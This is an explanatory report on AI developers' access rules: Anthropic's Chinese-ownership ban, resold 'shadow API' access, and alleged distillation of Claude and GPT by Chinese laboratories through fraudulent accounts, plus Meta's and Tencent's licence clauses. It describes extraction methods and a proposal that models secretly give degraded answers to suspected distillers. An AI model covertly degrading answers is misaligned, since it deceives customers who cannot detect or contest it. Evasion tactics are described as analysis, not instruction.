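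Enforcement probably changed more than the wording. Anthropic might have restricted about 90% of its active users in Russia by the end of November, according to Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026). Those users were in an unsupported country, so the location test had always excluded them. Kommersant reported that Anthropic linked the stricter approach to its planned stock-market listing, because it wanted to remove revenue from customers who broke the regional rules. Anthropic announced the update as a yearly revision. Both explanations could be true, since prospective shareholders would want to know how much revenue comes from customers the company may have to cut off.

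### Counting shares

A joint venture in Paris owned equally by a French company and a Chinese company would pass Anthropic's numerical test, because the Chinese share is not "more than 50%". It would fail if the limit were "50% or more", as it is in US sanctions and SpaceXSI's business terms.

The venture must also pass the general test of control. If the partners' agreement lets the Chinese company appoint the chief executive or cast the deciding vote on the board, Anthropic could reasonably refuse to serve the venture. If each partner can only veto the other's proposals, neither controls the venture alone, but the 2025 announcement does not specify whether a veto counts as control.

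When ownership is indirect, a company can control a firm while holding less than half of the economic interest in it. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. The Beijing company's economic interest in the German firm is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48%, so by that count the German firm passes the numerical test. But the Beijing company still controls the German firm, because it can outvote all the other shareholders of the Singapore company, which can outvote all the other shareholders of the German firm.

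Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to calculate indirect ownership. For sanctions, the US Treasury checks whether the stake at each step in the ownership chain is large enough, rather than multiplying the stakes together. The choice of method matters less than it seems for Anthropic, because a majority stake at every step normally gives control, and the general test excludes Chinese-controlled companies whatever the multiplied share.

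The table shows how the rule applies to these two structures and two others. In the last one, two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a start-up in Singapore.

| Structure | Chinese share, multiplied or added | Does one Chinese company have a majority at every step? | Likely result under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-50 joint venture | 50% | No | In, unless the Chinese partner has control by other means |
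| 80%, then 60% | 48% | Yes | Out, because of control |
| 51%, then 51%, then 51% | About 13% | Yes | Out, because of control |
| Two Chinese investors with 30% each | 60% | No | Out, if Anthropic adds their shares together |

Anthropic's text refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural, so the natural reading is that the two stakes in the start-up count together. But neither investor could win a vote alone, and they may have no common plan. The argument about Chinese control is therefore weaker for the start-up than for the German firm, even though the start-up's Chinese share is larger.

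All of this assumes that Anthropic knows who the shareholders are. To find the German firm's owner, it would have to check company records in Germany and then Singapore, or trust the firm to report its owners honestly.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that Chinese law can compel companies to help intelligence services. It says that companies under Chinese control find such demands hard to resist, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer, but it does not cite a particular law. The usual example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, whose Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about whether such duties apply to a subsidiary abroad. The dispute matters little here because the law applies to the parent company in China, and a parent with a majority stake can usually tell its subsidiary what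 to do.

So compulsion is possible, but Anthropic gave no example of a Chinese-owned customer that had received such a demand. An intelligence agency could demand a subsidiary's data whether or not the subsidiary used Claude. The bigger danger is that the agency, unable to open an account itself, would use the subsidiary's and hide its requests among thousands of ordinary ones. The ownership rule removes that option, but its value depends on how easily the agency could get access another way, such as by buying an account from a reseller.

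Other governments can compel companies too. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of the US Commerce Department's order in June 2026, and a European customer might worry about American suppliers for much the same reason. The best answer is that an American company can challenge its government in an independent court, while a Chinese company has little chance of doing so.

Anthropic also warned that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that eventually serve foreign armies and intelligence services. Its *Usage Policy* already forbids customers to develop weapons with Claude, and its staff monitor use for violations. The ownership rule therefore matters most for work that looks harmless. Staff would have no reason to stop a customer from writing delivery-scheduling software, for example, but an army could use that software too. In such cases, Anthropic can learn something from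 the customer's ownership that it can't learn from the requests. Ownership is more useful information about a drone manufacturer than about a carmaker or a games studio, but the rule applies equally to all three.

The concern about distillation is easier to connect to ownership. A Chinese laboratory's foreign subsidiary could collect Claude's answers under an ordinary business contract, and Anthropic has since accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models on a large scale. A ban on only Chinese-owned AI developers would address this and still let most other Chinese-owned businesses use Claude. But it would be hard to apply to a conglomerate such as Alibaba, which runs online shops and develops the Qwen models. One of its shopping subsidiaries could buy access to Claude and pass the answers to the Qwen developers.

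Anthropic's remaining reason is political: it wants powerful AI to "advance democratic interests". This fits the exclusion of China but not Anthropic's decision to serve Vietnam, Laos, Turkmenistan and the Gulf monarchies. Anthropic has also accepted investment from Gulf state funds. Under its rule, a private company in Stockholm may not use Claude if its majority owner is Chinese, even though a state-owned company in Hanoi may. The same announcement refers to "US and allied strategic interests", which better describes where the rule draws the line.

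### Harmless companies and commercial rivals

Ownership is an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Gothenburg and must obey Swedish law, but Zhejiang Geely Holding, a Chinese car group, has owned most of it since 2010. As worded, Anthropic's rule excludes Volvo just as it excludes a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese arms manufacturer. Yet a trading company in Dubai with no Chinese shareholders passes the ownership test even if it secretly works for the Chinese military.

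A defender of the rule could reply that Anthropic's argument is about pressure, and a good record does not protect a company from pressure. Checks on conduct may also come too late. Anthropic can check ownership before it opens an account, but once a customer has saved a million answers, closing the account doesn't get them back.

These replies support extra scrutiny more strongly than a complete ban. Anthropic could admit Chinese-owned companies that agreed to closer monitoring or outside audits. It already runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved customers access to Claude with adjusted safeguards. But vetting every Chinese-owned subsidiary would cost far more than refusing them all, and an audit might still miss a secret instruction from the parent company.

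The rule also affects employees, regardless of their nationality. A British programmer in London loses access to Claude at work if a Chinese group owns the employer, while a Chinese citizen at a British-owned firm keeps it. Some Chinese citizens have had trouble anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie. A connection from an unsupported place or signs of unauthorised resale can trigger these checks.

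EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes very different outcomes from Anthropic's checks on users. One subscriber passed a check with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on October 31, faced a second check on November 12 and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. Anthropic may have had further evidence against the accounts it closed, such as connections from China, or it may have made mistakes. It has not published how many people it checked or how many accounts it closed, so outsiders cannot estimate an error rate.

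Another objection is that keeping Claude from possible competitors helps Anthropic commercially, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Anthropic's announcement supports this objection. In it, the company warned that Chinese-controlled firms could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

In Anthropic's defence, the rule cost it sales, and an executive acknowledged that rivals could win the business it gave up, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. This is only modest evidence of a security motive, because a company might also give up some sales to slow its competitors. The rule's breadth is stronger evidence, because refusing to serve a carmaker doesn't protect Anthropic from competition, so rivalry can't explain the whole rule. Outlook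 Business also reported that Anthropic hoped giving up the sales would draw attention to the risks and strengthen the case for measures such as export controls. That hope is consistent with either motive, because export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### What the rule cost

In 2025, an Anthropic executive expected the ban to cost the company in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a large sum for it at the time. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion, which is a rate of $2.32 billion a year. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, the expected loss was 4% to 13% of revenue. The true share was probably towards the lower end, because sales were growing quickly.

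Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar or slightly higher figure in a February 2026 public statement about the company's dispute with the US Department of War. He said Anthropic had forgone "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He was defending the company's record on national security, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. The two figures also may not measure the same thing, because "linked to the Chinese Communist Party" is a different category from "more than 50% owned by companies in unsupported regions".

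Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. A loss of $300 million, less than 2% of that revenue, therefore mattered less to the company than it once had. But the excluded companies would presumably have increased their spending as other customers did, so the early estimates probably understate what the ban costs now.

Anthropic said in its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, and that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The estimate covers January to September, when total revenue was $33.24 billion. Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026) puts these customers'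 share at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion and describes it as income from buyers of unauthorised access.

That description is too narrow, because the filing's category covers every kind of violation, including fraud or distillation by a customer in a supported country. Among the customers Anthropic identified, those who broke the regional rules therefore paid it at most $2.33 billion, and perhaps much less. Anthropic received this money, whereas the earlier figures are for money it turned down. Even so, the company could not easily ignore the loss of these customers, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

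### Ownership tests elsewhere

The US government introduced its own ownership test in September 2025, the same month as Anthropic. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, keeps lists of foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply with certain American goods and technology. A listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule extended them to any company in which listed companies own 50% or more. It would cover a 50-50 joint venture with a listed Chinese company, which Anthropic's numerical test would not.

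The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks. On November 10, 2025, the US government suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. The US government could offer the suspension as a concession because it wanted things from China in return. Anthropic has no official sales in China to protect, so it has less reason to bargain over its ban.

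The Affiliates Rule is also more selective than Anthropic's ban. The law behind it lets the government list foreign persons it has determined to be a threat to national security or foreign policy, and a listed company can apply for removal. The rule would affect Volvo only if the government listed Geely. Anthropic excludes Volvo because of where Geely has its headquarters, without any finding about what Geely has done.

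The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips is closer to Anthropic's approach, because its licence requirement depends on where the companies using an overseas data centre, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered. An exporter has to follow the chain of ownership to the top to find the ultimate parent, so the German firm in the example above would probably count as Chinese, even though the multiplied share is only 48%. A 50-50 joint venture is harder to classify because it may have no single parent.

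The chip rule allows more harmless uses than Anthropic's ban does, since it exempts commercial recommender systems. A Chinese-owned online shop in Germany could run its product recommendations on American chips under that exemption, but it could not use Claude to write its product descriptions.

Anthropic's ownership test also goes further than the rules of at least two American competitors. SpaceXSI asks business customers about their owners only to screen for sanctions and export-control restrictions, which do not apply to most Chinese companies. OpenAI's list of supported countries covers location, not ownership. In October 2026, while Anthropic was restating its ownership test, OpenAI announced stricter rules for intermediaries. Since November 20, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI has required outside platforms that connect users directly to its models to get its approval, including routers,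 which pass each request to one of several companies' models. The platforms must also meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations by their users.

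## Resale, proxy accounts and distillation

Country lists and ownership tests work only if the developer knows who is using an account. Excluded users can hide their identity by buying access from a reseller, using an account in someone else's name or going through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic aimed its ownership rule at subsidiaries. Excluded users can still use the other two methods, and American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of using them to copy the developers' models on a large scale.

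### The market in resold access

Some companies have permission to offer other companies' models. OpenAI's business terms, for example, let customers build its models into products they offer to users. An unauthorised reseller sells access through its own accounts, ignores the developer's country list and does not disclose where its supply comes from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs" and measures how often researchers use them.

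One study examined code published with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 (23%) sent requests to at least one shadow API. A wider search of GitHub found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that had relied on them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. The true number of papers is probably higher, because the method misses those whose code is private.

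Buyers often do not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of service and model at three popular resellers. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Eleven combinations failed, three more differed substantially from the official version, and ten passed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprinting can only show which model is probably being used, and the other 14 services could be better or worse than these three.

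Excluded users may nevertheless pay less than legitimate customers. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that some resellers charge 5% to 30% of the official price because they draw on pools of low-cost accounts. But users of resold access have to trust a stranger with every request. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

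These drawbacks have not kept out the users whom developers most want to exclude. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The restrictions failed to keep the outputs from these researchers, who may not have had accounts themselves, since anyone who has saved a model's answers can pass them on.

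### Anthropic's counts

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter, which Reuters obtained.

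| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate count | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | More than 3,400 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate count | Unknown |
| The three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |

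Moonshot's accounts must have been at least five times as busy as the average for the three laboratories. The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many a laboratory needed, because resellers mix different customers' requests. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic.

The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, from April 22 to June 5. Its accounts together produced about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each averaged only about 26, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send. A limit on each account's usage would therefore have missed the campaign unless it was low enough to obstruct ordinary customers.

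According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning step by step, which a developer can use to teach another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers, which provides a score for a model to improve against in training, and collected inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic said Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

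DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. But the number of exchanges is a weak guide to how much a laboratory gained, because a small number of well-chosen answers can improve a particular skill. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train one of Alibaba's models further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). DeepSeek had 30 times as many exchanges as those researchers had answers.

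### The evidence that copying happened

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own records. The company attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. The News International reported OpenAI's claims that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had been raising the issue privately since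 shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Mahmood, a policy analyst who testified to the House in April 2026, noted that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

The US government then made the same accusation. A White House memo in April referred to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as PC Gamer reported, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named six companies. The table gives the agencies' claims as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

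| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| StepFun | Extracted reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
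| Z.AI | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The advisory adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had accused. It also dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter, so the two accusations seem to concern different episodes. The agencies probably relied partly on what the developers told them, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

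The best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a November 2026 report. It found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. In another paper, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to help train a model that coordinates AI agents. These papers leave no serious doubt that Chinese companies have distilled American models. They do not confirm the claims about fake accounts and tens of millions of exchanges, for which Anthropic and the US government are still the only public sources.

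Chinese officials have responded differently in public and in private. The embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", and in September its spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Their defence of distillation does not dispute that Chinese companies use it.

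DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing them. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

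### Contracts and the law

Distillation is common and legal in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from "adversarial" distillation, in which someone copies a model against its developer's wishes.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaigns clearly violated its terms on regional access and on training competing models. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Such terms may be hard to enforce against a laboratory that bought access through a reseller, because the laboratory may never have agreed to them. The developer's contract claim would then be mainly against the reseller, who may be anonymous.

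It is less clear whether the campaigns broke any law. US officials warned in Chengdu that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Opening accounts under false identities could be illegal even where distillation is not.

Washington has also hesitated to use the powers it has. An interagency committee judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but as of June 2026 the Commerce Department had held off adding the company to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, Freifeld reported. The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies that month, and Alibaba is challenging the decision.

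### How much distillation explains

*China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026) estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months in mid-2026. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. In a passage of the advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Anthropic makes the more modest claim that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

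Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. This contradicts the US official's claim but not Anthropic's, because one factor among several can still be significant.

Both sides of this dispute have an interest in whether Chinese laboratories owe their progress to distillation. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that progress that comes from copying is not evidence that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. People close to Chinese developers would prefer to credit the developers' own engineers.

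The seven-month lag could fit either explanation. A laboratory that copies has to wait for the original model, so it would always be some months behind, but a laboratory working independently with fewer chips might be just as far behind. A better test would be to train the same model with and without outputs from American models and compare the results. The Chinese laboratories are best placed to do this, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

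Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to AsiaOne. Its appeal is that it saves money, because a laboratory can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training. Distillation is therefore a more convincing explanation for low costs than for high performance. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

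Public evidence supports the view that distillation helped Chinese developers catch up, perhaps substantially, but doesn't show that it was the main reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at stopping the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the companies succeed and Chinese progress then slows sharply, the US government's explanation will look much stronger.

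### Countermeasures and their cost to other users

Developers could stop most resale by checking every customer thoroughly, but few customers would tolerate the checks. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described this as a tradeoff between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and judged that the leading companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success".

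*Identity checks* make false accounts harder to open. Anthropic asks some users for identity documents and has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes most often exploited. Students, researchers and small companies therefore face the extra paperwork. An identity document shows only who opened an account, so the check does little if the holder lets someone else use it. A user who passes one check may still lose access later, as some Claude subscribers did.

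*Detection of unusual traffic* focuses on how accounts behave instead. Anthropic's software searches for large volumes of repetitive requests on a narrow subject from accounts that appear to act together. Some legitimate customers, such as a company that runs thousands of similar contracts through Claude, behave the same way. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 innocent customers.

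Detection can also damage trust in the product. In March 2026 Anthropic added code to Claude Code to detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. After an outside developer discovered it, Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool from July 10. Anthropic said that the code was meant to combat distillation and that it would remove it, according to The News International. Alibaba had reason to object to software that secretly checked its employees' computers for ties to China. But Anthropic's ownership rule had already excluded Alibaba's staff for ten months, so the ban suggests that some of them had been using Claude Code despite the rule.

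*Altered answers* are a more aggressive response. The agencies advised developers to subtly change a model's answers to suspected distillers, which would spoil those answers as training material. They proposed informing legitimate researchers but not the suspects. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. An outright block would at least let such a customer complain or go elsewhere, but it would also alert a real distiller, who could then switch to another account.

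*Sharing signals* lets one developer warn others about an account or a pattern of requests. Resellers spread their traffic over several companies' services, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sharing can also spread mistakes. A customer whom Anthropic wrongly suspects can now turn to OpenAI, but OpenAI might refuse them too if it acts on Anthropic's warning without checking it.

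Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required approval for intermediaries, which are services that give users direct access to its models. An app that uses a model only to run its own features does not need approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). In the same policy revision, OpenAI clarified its restrictions on using outputs to train substitutes for its models, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

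Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and coordinate enforcement, so that a user banned from one service cannot move to another. Huxiu describes a reseller that has more than 2 million users and allows anonymous payment. Because it cannot coordinate bans on people it is unable to identify, it would have to change its business drastically or give up OpenAI's models. Users with good reasons for anonymity would also lose that option.

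Errors could be hard to correct under such a system. OpenAI already lets customers attach an identifier to each of their users, and it can block identifiers linked to suspicious biology or chemistry requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and an organisation with repeated violations can lose access altogether.

Huxiu argues that OpenAI also wants to protect its revenue from cut-price resellers. It believes OpenAI chose to license intermediaries rather than eliminate them because they reach customers OpenAI cannot easily serve itself and can help it spot distillers. Approval may also favour large, established platforms such as OpenRouter over small competitors that cannot afford compliance.

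The rule will probably do more to reform legitimate intermediaries than to shut down the shadow market. According to the advisory, Chinese companies sent some requests through outside platforms that removed identifying information, and OpenAI can now make approval depend on ending that practice. The anonymous operators Zhang and colleagues found were already breaking developers' bans on resale and are unlikely to apply for approval.

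## Country clauses in Meta's and Tencent's licences

A developer that hosts its own model can close a user's account. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, have relied mainly on licences to try to restrict models whose weights people download and run themselves. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from developers in the European Union. It also banned military use of Llama, then made exceptions for the United States and some allies. Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from many of its Hunyuan models.

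### What a licence can do

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, provided they follow a separate acceptable-use policy. Anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the weights agrees to the terms. If a user breaks them, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the weights. Any lawsuit over the agreement must take place in California.

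Meta has to learn of a breach before it can act on it. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see the prompts people enter into a downloaded model or the model's outputs. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* includes an email address for reporting violations. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on tips and on violators who publish their work.

Even a known violator may be hard to sue. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because they come from a training process rather than a human author. Without copyright, Meta would have to sue for breach of contract, which is a weaker claim against someone who got a copy from a third party and never clicked to accept the licence.

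A developer can also block downloads. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the model-sharing site Hugging Face displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access to the multimodal versions in the EU. But the licence allows people elsewhere to redistribute the weights, so the block affects only the official source.

### Llama's exclusion of European developers

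A multimodal model handles images or other media as well as text. Meta released its first multimodal Llama models on September 25, 2024, as part of Llama 3.2. Under its acceptable-use policy, Meta did not license them to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. These users could still use the text-only models, as well as products that other companies built on the multimodal ones.

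Meta repeated the clause for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Llama 3.3 handles only text, as Meta confirmed in the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, so the clause excluded nobody. The Llama 4 models are all multimodal, so the clause excluded European developers from all of them.

When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models in Europe, it blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. The dispute was more about privacy law than the EU's AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta had already paused plans to train AI on European users' posts, under pressure from privacy groups. Meta argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

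Critics saw the exclusion as pressure on regulators. Six days before Llama 3.2 came out, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and dozens of other executives and researchers had warned in an open letter that unclear rules could leave Europe without access to open multimodal models. The clause gave European developers a reason to repeat that complaint to their governments.

The wording also fits the privacy explanation poorly. The GDPR applies in Norway and Iceland, and Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU, but Meta did not exclude these countries. Its lawyers knew the difference between the EU and the European Economic Area, because the same licence names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for the whole Area and Switzerland. Meta also let American companies sell Europeans products that contained the models, so the clause did not keep the models away from European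 users' data.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board removed some of the uncertainty by advising that developers could, in some circumstances, rely on "legitimate interest" to train models on personal data. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts after all, but it kept the exclusion when it released Llama 4 that month. Privacy law may explain why Meta added the clause, but it doesn't explain well why Meta kept it. The AI Act is a more plausible reason, since its duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025.

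The clause also drew an objection on principle from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That definition forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of activity, so both the European exclusion and the military ban conflict with it. The initiative has rejected Meta's description of Llama as open source since 2023. Meta's executives have kept using the term, but in its own FAQ the company answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it has "a bespoke commercial license".

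### Tencent's territorial clause

Tencent's licences grant rights only within a "Territory", defined as the world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The clause appeared in the licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released on December 3, 2024, and in later licences for 3D, text and image models. The licence that Tencent (2025) published for Hunyuan Image 3.0 on September 28, 2025, forbids using, modifying, distributing or displaying the model outside the Territory.

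Meta's test depends on where a developer is based, while Tencent's depends on where the use takes place. The table shows how both tests apply to some hypothetical users.

| User | Multimodal Llama 4 | Hunyuan Image 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| French company working in Paris | No | No |
| American company's engineers in Berlin | Yes | No |
| French company's engineers at a branch in Brazil | No | Yes |
| British company working in London | Yes | No |
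| Person in Madrid using an American app built on the model | Yes | No |

If the Brazilian branch were a separate company, Meta would allow it to use Llama 4, as long as its French affiliate took no part in the development.

Tencent's clause is broader than Meta's because it also covers outputs. For example, an advertising agency in Brazil may generate a picture with Hunyuan but may not display it in Paris. But under the licence Tencent "claims no rights" in what users generate, so it could probably stop the display only by suing the agency in Hong Kong for breach of contract.

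The rule confused some of the users it restricted. In the forum thread *Hunyuan License?*, a user in the EU asked whether they could make videos with the model, post them on YouTube or sell them, and mentioned a rumour that an online personality had taken a video down because of the licence. This uncertainty would lead a cautious user to give up on the model, though Tencent would be unlikely to notice a careless user who kept using it.

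The licence does not explain the choice of countries. In early December 2024 the EU had a general AI law but Britain and South Korea did not, although South Korea's parliament passed one later that month. All three have strict data-protection laws, so privacy is more likely to be the common factor, though this is an inference.

Despite the exclusion, Tencent's cloud division advertised AI services, including Hunyuan, to South Korean companies in July 2025, according to a Tencent announcement. A hosted service is easier to adjust when a regulator objects. Whether or not Tencent intended it, the exclusion pushed law-abiding Korean customers towards the hosted version, which Tencent could charge for.

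### Military use for allies

Meta's acceptable-use policy forbids using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US government agencies working on defence and national security, and for their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. A spokesperson confirmed that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, would get similar access. NDTV noted that Israel was not on the list.

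*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Meta had added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and EU institutions. Access for NATO's institutions does not mean access for every member's armed forces, and Poland and Spain, for example, were not named. Meta said it would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

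Meta's public use policy for Llama 4, published five months after the first exception, still bans military use and names no exempt countries. An allied defence ministry therefore relies on Meta's announcements or on separate permission, and Meta could presumably withdraw either more easily than a right written into the licence.

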